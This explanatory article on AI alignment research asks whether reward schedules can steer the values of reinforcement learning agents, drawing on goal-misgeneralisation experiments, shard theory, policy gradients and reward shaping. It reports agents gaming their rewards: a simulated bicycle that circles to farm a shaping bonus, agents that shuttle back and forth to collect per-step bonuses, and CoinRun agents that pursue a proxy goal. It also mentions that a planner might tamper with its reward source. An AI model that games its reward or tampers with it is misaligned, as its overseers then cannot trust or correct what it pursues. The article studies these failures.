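# Can the final values of a reinforcement learning agent be reliably steered by changing the reward schedule?

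## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how its actions turned out. A training method then adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for board games, robots and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. The reward does not include the reason it was given, so an agent that collects plenty of it may have come to pursue what its designers had in mind, or something else that happened to earn the same reward. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how far designers can choose what an agent ends up pursuing by deciding what to reward, how much, when and in what order.

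### Agents, rewards and schedules

The basic loop, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, runs as follows. At each step the agent observes something of its environment, and its policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, picks an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the numerical weights inside it. The environment responds with a new observation, and a reward comes with it. A run of steps with a beginning and an end, such as one game, is an episode. If $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $R(s_t, a_t)$ the reward, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

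$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0, \pi\right],$$

the total reward that the policy can expect from its starting point $s_0$. Nobody shows the agent the right action. It has to hit on good actions by trying them.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes. Each episode places the agent in a new maze with a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent receives a picture of the maze and can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. If the agent hasn't reached the object after 200 steps, the episode ends. One stage of training lasts three million steps.

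Rewards change an agent's policy during training, but usually not during deployment, when the weights stay fixed and the agent acts on the policy that its past rewards produced.

A reward schedule has a size, a timing and an order. In these mazes, the sizes are +1 and 0.1. The positive reward comes only on arrival, though a designer could instead give a small reward for each step closer. The order is whether the agent trains on red crosses before or after black rings. The schedule also includes the choice of training situations, since a reward can only act in situations the agent meets. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner, and it still went there after they moved the cheese. They then let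 the cheese appear anywhere within a patch around the corner, and made the patch larger from one training run to the next. The larger the patch, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere, although it kept relying on location until the patch was quite large. The reward for reaching the cheese was the same in every run, so the learned goal shifted because the mazes changed.

### What counts as a final value

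An agent's final values are the goals it pursues after training. Researchers measure them by observing what the agent chooses when possible goals conflict. This requires no assumption about whether the agent has an inner life. The informative situations are out of distribution, meaning unlike those in training, because rewards would have pushed the agent towards one side of any conflict it met in training. Brown and Young therefore put their trained agents in mazes with two objects. They used 24 objects in four colours and six shapes, some of which had never served as goals, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. For every pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

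Nothing in the training obliged these choices to hang together. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score and supposed that an agent prefers object A to object B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{score}(A) - \mathrm{score}(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If an agent favoured A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could fit its choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs picked out the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter about 90% of the time. At least for agents in mazes, then, talk of goals describes something real in the behaviour.

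Success in training cannot replace this kind of measurement. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earn exactly the same reward in every training episode, so a perfect training record is consistent with either goal. The researchers tested which one the agent had learned by offering it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

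Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the rewarded one only in training. It differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent acts incompetently and achieves no goal.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order drawn at random for each episode. When it was placed with an "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the anti-expert and kept following even as it received negative rewards, which were correct. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that must hold before this can happen. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new places, and there must be a proxy, a feature that correlates with the reward in training but not later. Almost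 any realistic task meets both conditions. Once they hold, Langosco and colleagues argue, the outcome depends mostly on which goals are easier to learn with the given network and training method. A reward schedule can rule out some goals by making them earn less reward, but when several goals earn the same reward, something else determines which one the agent learns.

### The seventh thesis

In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan summarised shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, in nine theses. The programme's central idea is that a trained agent is made up of shards, which are influences on its decisions that it learned from past rewards and that are active in some contexts. The seventh thesis is that designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule. Chan himself thought this was possible in principle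 but hard in practice.

The thesis contains two claims. The weaker claim is that training reliably determines an agent's values, so anyone with a full enough description of the training could predict what the agent will pursue. The stronger claim is that designers can start from the values they want and work out a course of training that produces them. The shard theorists allowed that people might gain this knowledge only after AI had transformed the world.

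Brown and Young give the weaker claim a precise form. Write $\Omega$ for a sequence of training stages and $\Pi_\Omega$ for the predicted choices of an agent that has gone through it. The task is to find a rule $\Omega \mapsto \Pi_\Omega$ that predicts real agents' choices as closely as possible. To control an agent's values, a designer must instead find an $\Omega$ that yields some chosen $\Pi^*$, and a good prediction rule does not guarantee that one exists. Brown and Young's agents learned shapes more readily than colours, and black least readily. A designer who wanted an agent to care about blackness whatever the shape might be able to predict every failure and still have no schedule that succeeds. The designer must also be able to state $\Pi^*$, which is easy for crosses and rings but much harder for honesty.

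Rewards are also only one of the factors that determine an agent's final values. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a summary whose author deliberately avoided reading Chan's while writing it, lists the others: the agent's initial weights, the environment, the curriculum and the learning algorithm. The algorithm includes any exploration bonus and the method of credit assignment, which determines which earlier actions and computations a reward strengthens. Before attributing a change in values to the reward schedule, an experimenter has to hold these other factors fixed or show that they make no difference.

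### Why path dependence is not control

Shard theorists also expect values to be strongly path dependent, meaning that they depend on the order and accidents of training as well as its total content. Designers can use this for steering only if the effects are predictable. For example, training on crosses and then rings might always give one set of preferences, and the reverse order another. But it might instead be that swapping a handful of episodes tips the agent one way or the other, and nobody can say beforehand which. Brown and Young conclude that their agents' values are path dependent with an underlying structure, which puts the mazes nearer the predictable case.

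*Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two properties that the term "path dependence" tends to cover. The first is how much the finished models differ when only the random seed changes (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run). The second is how much a deliberate intervention early in training changes the finished model. The post offers a guess that the two rise and fall together, but leaves open that they might not.

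A commenter below the post argued that almost every random starting point might lead to the same end state while a simple early nudge leads to another, and offered a small experiment in support. A network with two layers, each 500 units wide, learned to draw a boundary between two classes of points. Training with no penalty on the size of the weights gave one boundary. Applying a penalty for about the first hundred steps and then removing it gave a different boundary, which was still there at least 5,000 steps later. Someone else in the thread agreed that such nudges very probably exist but declined to call this path dependence, since the path would make no difference in ordinary runs. The name hardly matters to a designer, who can use the nudge either way. The experiment used a toy classifier and no rewards, so it shows that the effects of early interventions can last, but not how often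 they do in reinforcement learning.

If path dependence is weak, the order of training and chance events have little lasting effect on the agent's values. Designers then can't steer those values by intervening early, but they may still be able to steer them in other ways, such as by choosing what to reward and in which situations. Results would also be somewhat more consistent, since two laboratories that follow roughly the same recipe should get roughly the same agent.

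### Three tests of reliability

Steering is "reliable", in a sense that experiments can check, if the agent's resulting values are consistent across random seeds, correctly predict its behavior in new situations, and persist through later training.

Agreement across seeds means that the same schedule produces the same values when only the random seed changes. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the yellow-line maze in a simpler form and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed. They then ran each agent through 1,000 new mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several showed no preference, even though they navigated as well as before. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. The cause seems to be that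 screens make yellow by mixing red and green light. An agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. Both work equally well in training, and the seed determines which one the agent uses. The same schedule therefore reliably produced agents that could navigate, but their goals depended partly on chance.

Agreement between training runs is not enough for reliable steering, because every run may produce the same result without anyone having wanted or foreseen it. The original yellow-line agents favoured yellow in several runs with different seeds, so a designer who had meant them to collect lines would have been wrong about each one. Someone who knows how an agent was trained must also be able to predict what it will choose in new situations, before anyone tests it there. A rule does not count as a prediction if it was fitted to the same choices it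 is judged on.

Whether values survive later training matters because training rarely stops at the point where a designer is satisfied. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* describes a hypothetical case in which a desirable structure forms early and looks stable for most of the run. A new component then arises late and destroys it, along with any safety property that depended on it. A designer who measured the agent's values halfway through such a run would report success and be wrong about the finished agent.

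### How language models reach the reward stage

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model works through billions or trillions of examples. For text, its task is to predict what comes next, and the result is a base model, fluent and knowledgeable but not yet suited to any particular job. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate a much smaller set of chosen example answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model now produces its own answers, and a reward scores them, based either on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes this stage as

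$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)],$$

with $\theta$ for the model's weights and $x$ for an answer the model itself has produced. This is the maze agent's objective again. The model is the policy, the words it writes are its actions, and an episode is one answer or one task.

A maze agent begins with random weights and no real goals, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of writing about people and their aims before it receives its first reward. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. If they are right, reward mostly selects and adjusts existing dispositions, and the same schedule could lead to different values in a model with different pretraining.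 It is uncertain how long this will hold. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, notes that the scale of this later training grew substantially during 2025, and leaves open whether it also gives models goals that belong to no simulated character.

Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the model meets their specification. This method can work without a theory of how values form or a way to predict them from the reward schedule, but it can correct only the values that the tests reveal.

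## How one reward changes an agent

Many training methods adjust an agent's weights with a policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if above-average reward followed it. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Developers still use versions of it to train language models.

### One update, step by step

The agent first plays an episode with its current policy, while the training program records every situation, action and reward. For each action, the program adds up the rewards that came after it and subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the agent usually earns from that situation. It then adjusts the weights so that the action becomes more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. With the step size written out, the rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is

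$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. $G_t$ is the return, the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and $b(s_t)$ is the baseline for the situation $s_t$. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. Applying $\nabla_\theta$ to the logarithm of that probability gives one number for each weight, which is how fast the logarithm would rise if that weight rose slightly. Many versions discount later rewards.

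The difference $G_t - b(s_t)$ estimates the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the agent's typical choice in that situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers not to mistake the baseline for a penalty. It makes the updates less noisy but leaves their average direction alone, because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to one:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

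Anything that doesn't depend on the action therefore cancels out on average. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the same fact to show why an action gets no credit for rewards earned before it. Because the cancellation holds only on average, any single batch of episodes can push the weights in a somewhat different direction from the true gradient.

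The training program needs no model of the environment for any of this. It only has to run the policy and observe the rewards.

### What gets the credit

The sum in the update includes only actions the agent took, so even a huge reward behind a door has no effect on the weights until the agent goes through the door. When a bad result makes one action less likely, the others become more likely, including some the agent has never tried. In the simplest policies, though, this gain goes mainly to actions that were already likely, regardless of the reward they would have earned. An early habit can therefore stop the agent from ever trying an action the designer wants to reward.

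Credit also spreads widely across the actions the agent took. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a high-reward episode raises the probability of every action in it, including pointless detours. In the policy gradient that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives for language models, a single reward $R(x, y)$ for the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ multiplies the gradient of the whole answer's probability. If an answer contains a correct calculation and a flattering opening line, one good score makes both more likely.

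Much of this misplaced credit cancels out over many episodes, because detours also occur in episodes that go badly. But credit remains for anything that accompanies the reward every time.

Each weight in the network changes according to how strongly it influenced the probability of the chosen action. If two computations favoured a rewarded action, the update strengthens both, even if the designer had only one in mind, because the formula doesn't include the designer's intent.

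### A worked example

Consider an agent that makes one choice per episode, left or right, and gets a reward of 1 if it finds a coin and 0 if it doesn't. It has two weights. One, $w_r$, is a plain tendency to go right. The other, $w_c$, is a tendency to go towards the coin. The agent goes right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w_r + w_c x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and $x$ is $+1$ if the coin is on the right and $-1$ if it is on the left. In training the coin is always on the right.

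Both weights start at zero, so the agent goes right half the time and the baseline, the average reward, is 0.5. Suppose the agent goes right and finds the coin. The advantage is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The gradient for each weight is its input times $1 - P(\text{right})$, which is also 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, chosen for simplicity, each weight rises by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the probability of going right becomes $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%. If the agent had gone left and found nothing, the advantage and the gradient would both have been $-0.5$, so each weight would still have risen by 0.25.

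The two weights change by the same amount in every training episode because their inputs are identical. When they add up to 6, each is 3, and the agent goes right 99.8% of the time. Moving the coin to the left then makes the sum $3 - 3 = 0$, and the agent goes right exactly half the time.

Such an even split is unusual, because one feature is normally easier for the network to pick up than the other. A coin may be only a few pixels on a busy screen. Let its signal $x$ be $+v$ or $-v$, with strength $v = 0.5$. Each update now changes $w_c$ half as much as it changes $w_r$. The weak signal also halves the effect of $w_c$ on the choice, so the coin has a quarter as much influence as the tendency to go right. When the total again reaches 6, that tendency contributes 4.8 and the coin 1.2. With the coin on the left, the sum is $4.8 - 1.2 = 3.6$, and the agent runs away from the coin 97% of the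 time.

For a training total of $L$, the general result is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{coin on the left}) = \sigma\!\left(L\,\frac{1 - v^2}{1 + v^2}\right).$$

| Strength of the coin signal | Goes right, coin on the right | Goes right, coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 65% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 3% |

Longer training strengthens the tilt. With $v = 0.5$, raising the total from 2 to 6 increases the agent's success rate in training episodes from 88% to 99.8%, and the share of changed episodes in which it goes the wrong way from 77% to 97%.

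A larger reward wouldn't change the balance between the two weights, since it multiplies the changes to both by the same factor. To change the balance, the designer has to include levels where the coin is on the left. In such a level, the trained agent with $v = 0.5$ will probably go right and get nothing, but its baseline there is only about 0.03, so the update changes each weight by less than 0.001. In the 2.7% of cases where it goes left, it finds the coin, and a single update lowers $w_r$ by 0.95 and raises $w_c$ by 0.47. Nearly all the correction comes from these rare moves. Averaged over both outcomes, $w_r$ falls by about 0.026, whereas the same level at the start of training would have lowered it by 0.25, nearly ten times as much.

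Real networks learn their own features and have far more than two weights, so these percentages predict nothing about them. To learn about real networks, researchers had to train agents on an actual coin game.

### The coin game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of which move, to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent reaches the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

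Three years later, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used the game to test an agent's goals in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper on goal misgeneralisation. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, using PPO, a more elaborate policy-gradient method. Then they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident on the way.

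Because the agent can get the coin by accident, the coin count is a poor measure of what it was pursuing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained such an agent and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that moved or jumped right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a cleaner check, in which making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward, averaged over ten random seeds.

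Koch and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and supplies the baseline in this kind of training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same rewards had produced different substitutes for the coin in the critic and the policy. The critic assigned high value to reaching the end wall, while the policy was to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before it, but the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far.

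To see how much variety would correct the goal, Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Agents ran past the coin to the end less often as the share of these levels grew, and even 2% cut these failures to roughly a third. However, agents died or got stuck more often, which offset part of the expected gain in coins collected.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a different change to the training levels, in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level. Agents trained this way learned to collect the coin wherever it appeared in testing. Like the mouse and cheese experiment, this is an early case of steering an agent's goal by choosing its training situations, and here surprisingly little variety was enough.

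The share of levels that must distinguish the intended goal from its proxy for an agent to learn the intended goal depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied this share. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. When it was the corner where the cheese usually lay, or keys that the agent needed to open chests, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%.

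They also proved why training can fail when few levels separate the two goals. Suppose rewards are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the share of levels that separate the goals. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $q$ in average reward. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it can therefore end with such an agent whenever $q \le \varepsilon$. With $q$ at 1%, for instance, the agent might earn 0.99 on average and fail in every level that separates the goals. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in real training.

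A designer who doesn't know what the proxy is can still look for levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that keep selecting levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. An agent that always heads for the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels. In the corner game, every version of this worked with a 1% share of such levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games at every non-zero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

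Without that exact calculation, the most flexible method did worse in the keys-and-chests game than training on randomly chosen levels. It estimated the best possible reward in a level from the agent's best result there so far, and the agent seldom did well in the important levels by chance. The methods also need a correct reward in those levels and a way to generate the levels, which is easy with a maze generator.

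### Turner's argument

The CoinRun agent pursued neither the coin nor the reward. Alex Turner, one of the founders of shard theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training by reward does not generally produce reward optimisers, which the essay defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, and these need not be about reward.

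In one of the essay's examples, a person goes out for pizza with friends. The taste sets off a reward in the brain, and the credit goes to whatever thoughts led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone." Thoughts about reward get credit only if the person had them.

Turner then imagines a human who presses a button to reward an AI for putting trash in a bin. The rewards build up the AI's habits of recognising trash, picking it up and throwing it away. If the AI later works out what the button does, it still has no obvious motive to press it. Pressing it would train the AI to care about the button, and less trash would then reach the bin.

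Training that selects for agents that get a lot of reward selects equally for those that want the reward itself and those that want something that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they mostly want other things.

Another objection is based on theorems that certain methods eventually find the policy with the highest possible reward. These theorems assume very thorough exploration, but Turner points out that a real agent would quickly destroy itself if it tried every action at least once.

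The CoinRun result fits this account, since the agent ran on to places where it had only ever been rewarded when the coin was there. But it is weak evidence for the larger claim. The agent saw only the game screen, and nothing on it represented reward separately from the game, so the agent could hardly have learned to prefer reward to coins. Agents that already have some concept of reward are harder cases, because Turner's own account implies that thoughts about reward are reinforced like any others if they help produce a rewarded action.

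Turner has since narrowed the argument. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the claim that reward only reinforces existing computations, because updates can also create new ones. In September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without a model of the environment to plan with. In 2025, Turner acknowledged that pretraining can give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that human feedback may well reinforce them. Some critics go further, arguing that training on a broad range of tasks favours reward-seeking.

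In a later review posted with *Reward is not the optimization target*, the reviewer was sympathetic to complaints that Turner had gone too far, but defended the basic point that nobody should assume agents seek reward by definition. The claim that a trained agent will seek reward is a prediction and needs an argument.

### Agents that plan

The clearest exception is an agent that plans with an explicit model of reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible continuations before it moves and favours those with the best estimated chance of winning. Its training rewards winning, so it does choose actions for the reward it expects. Turner accepts AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward by definition, as a theoretical exception of this kind, but doubts that training real systems leads to anything like it.

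Critics answered that ordinary policy-gradient training can produce a planner too. Suppose an agent has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, the network never switches. Now give the network a memory, show it the rewards it has received, and move the reward between the levers many times during training. This network can learn to change levers after a few failures, and will still do so once its weights are fixed. REINFORCE could have trained both networks.

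An agent may learn to use a different method from the one that trained it, which limits what Turner's restriction to model-free methods can rule out. The designer's task also depends on which method the agent learns. The behavior of an agent that runs on old habits depends on which actions past rewards strengthened, but a planner acts on the reward it predicts, so its designer has to worry about how it will estimate reward in new situations and whether it could tamper with the source.

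A planner's predictions also come from past rewards, and can fail in the same way as habits. The critic in the CoinRun agent gave its highest estimates of future reward beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The agent didn't use those estimates to choose its moves, but a planner that did would probably have run to the wall and stayed there, missing the coin even though it was seeking reward.

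## The size and timing of rewards

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to earn one, and until then it has little to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to keep a bicycle upright and steer it to a goal. They rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

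### Bonuses that cancel out

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that cannot have this effect. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the ordinary reward plus

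$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. The agent generally gains a bonus when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses it when it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best with or without this bonus.

A short proof adds up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. In the form that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses, the discounted sum is

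$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first bonus contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last. The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, because it hasn't acted yet. If the final potential is zero, every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given starting point, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal, and that Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

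In a task that never ends, the final potential term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set the final potential to zero. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. The agent compares $1000\gamma$ with $100 + 10\gamma$ and prefers the ending worth 0 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. An episode that stops at a time limit can end in any state the agent has reached, so the potential must be zero there as well.

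The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the difference from the bicycle's bonus with a corridor of four squares in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent starts on the first square. Each move between squares gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100, without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). One designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right between squares. Another gives the squares potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal a potential of 0, so that a move to the right between squares adds 3 and a move to the left subtracts 3.

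| Route to the goal | No bonus | Bonus for moving right | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| A hundred steps back on the way | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the first designer's bonus, the agent loses 2 and gains 3 on each step back and forth, so it gets the most reward by shuttling for as long as it can. With the second designer's bonus, the agent loses exactly as much by taking a detour as it did originally.

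Even large or wrong potentials can't change which policy is best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model's estimates of an agent's progress as potentials. In a task with three situations, the paper tested misleading potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the reward, and the best policy stayed the same. Poor estimates can still slow the learning.

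Designers can also change the potentials during training. The cancellation still works if the bonus uses the potential of each situation as it stood when the agent left the first and arrived at the next. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in 2012, according to Bahrpeyma's 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A designer could therefore strengthen or withdraw the guidance halfway through. The guarantee is weaker if the potentials depend on the agent's changing estimates, because it then applies to a larger problem that includes those estimates as part of the situation.

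Potential-based bonuses are the only safe bonuses that depend on single moves when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares two common alternatives. A bonus paid once for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it may still make the agent prefer a route that passes the milestone. A bonus paid at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for delaying the end of the task.

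### What the theorem leaves open

Training usually stops before the agent has found the best policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, during training, potential-based bonuses can have the same effect as different starting estimates in Q-learning. This method keeps a table of estimated future rewards, one for each action in each situation. Suppose one learner receives the bonuses and another receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every estimate for situation $s$. Given the same experiences, both make the same changes to their tables. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided the choice depends only on differences between the estimates.

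An agent's initial value estimates strongly affect how fast it learns. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal for the first time. In a deterministic environment, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time. Two potentials that leave the best policy unchanged can therefore produce very different agents by the time training stops. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence between potentials and initial estimates holds exactly for neural networks.

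In the policy-gradient update, the bonus can even drop out altogether. If the final potential is zero, the bonuses from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. The return $G_t$ changes by that amount, and so does an accurate baseline:

$$\big(G_t - \Phi(s_t)\big) - \big(b(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = G_t - b(s_t).$$

The same episodes then produce the same update with or without the bonus. In practice the bonus does influence learning, because the baseline is a learned estimate that starts out wrong, and many methods also use that estimate in place of rewards the agent has yet to collect. But this influence comes through errors in the estimates, so the bonus is a poor way to choose an agent's values.

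The theorem also implies that a bonus based on potentials preserves ties. In CoinRun training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward, and from any given start the bonus adds the same amount to both. It might affect which goal the network learns first, but it can't make the intended goal earn more reward than the proxy. The bonus also doesn't act on the agent after training. To make one goal earn more than the other, a designer has to use a bonus that isn't based on potentials or include situations in which the two goals require different actions.

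### When size makes no difference

In the worked example with the coin, a larger reward acted like a higher learning rate. Some methods remove even that effect. Developers often train language models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. For answer $j$ with reward $r_j$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

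where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose a model writes four answers and only the last is right. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. If the right answer earns 10 instead, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 5, and the advantages are again −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Adding a constant to all four rewards changes nothing either. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which makes a negligible difference here.)

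Because GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each question, a designer can't make one kind of question more important by giving it larger rewards. If the reward for a good answer is 10 on honesty questions and 1 on arithmetic questions, both kinds produce the same advantages whenever the same share of answers is good. The designer would have to include more honesty questions or give them more weight after normalization.

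The relative sizes of rewards within a group still matter. Suppose the reward has two parts, one for a correct answer and one for a short answer, and the model writes one answer of each possible kind. The table shows each answer's advantage under three choices of weights for the two parts.

| Answer | Equal weights | Correctness counts three times as much | Brevity counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
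| Correct and short | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct but long | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| Wrong and long | −1.22 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

The weights determine whether training favours a long correct answer over a short wrong one. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change any number in the table.

Changing the weight on a reward can have little effect in a real run. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a language model with seven billion parameters on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by less than half a percentage point. It clearly rose only when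 the weight was lowered to 0.25. The model learned to be brief within about the first hundred steps of training because brevity is much easier than correctness, and it did so even though this led to fewer correct answers.

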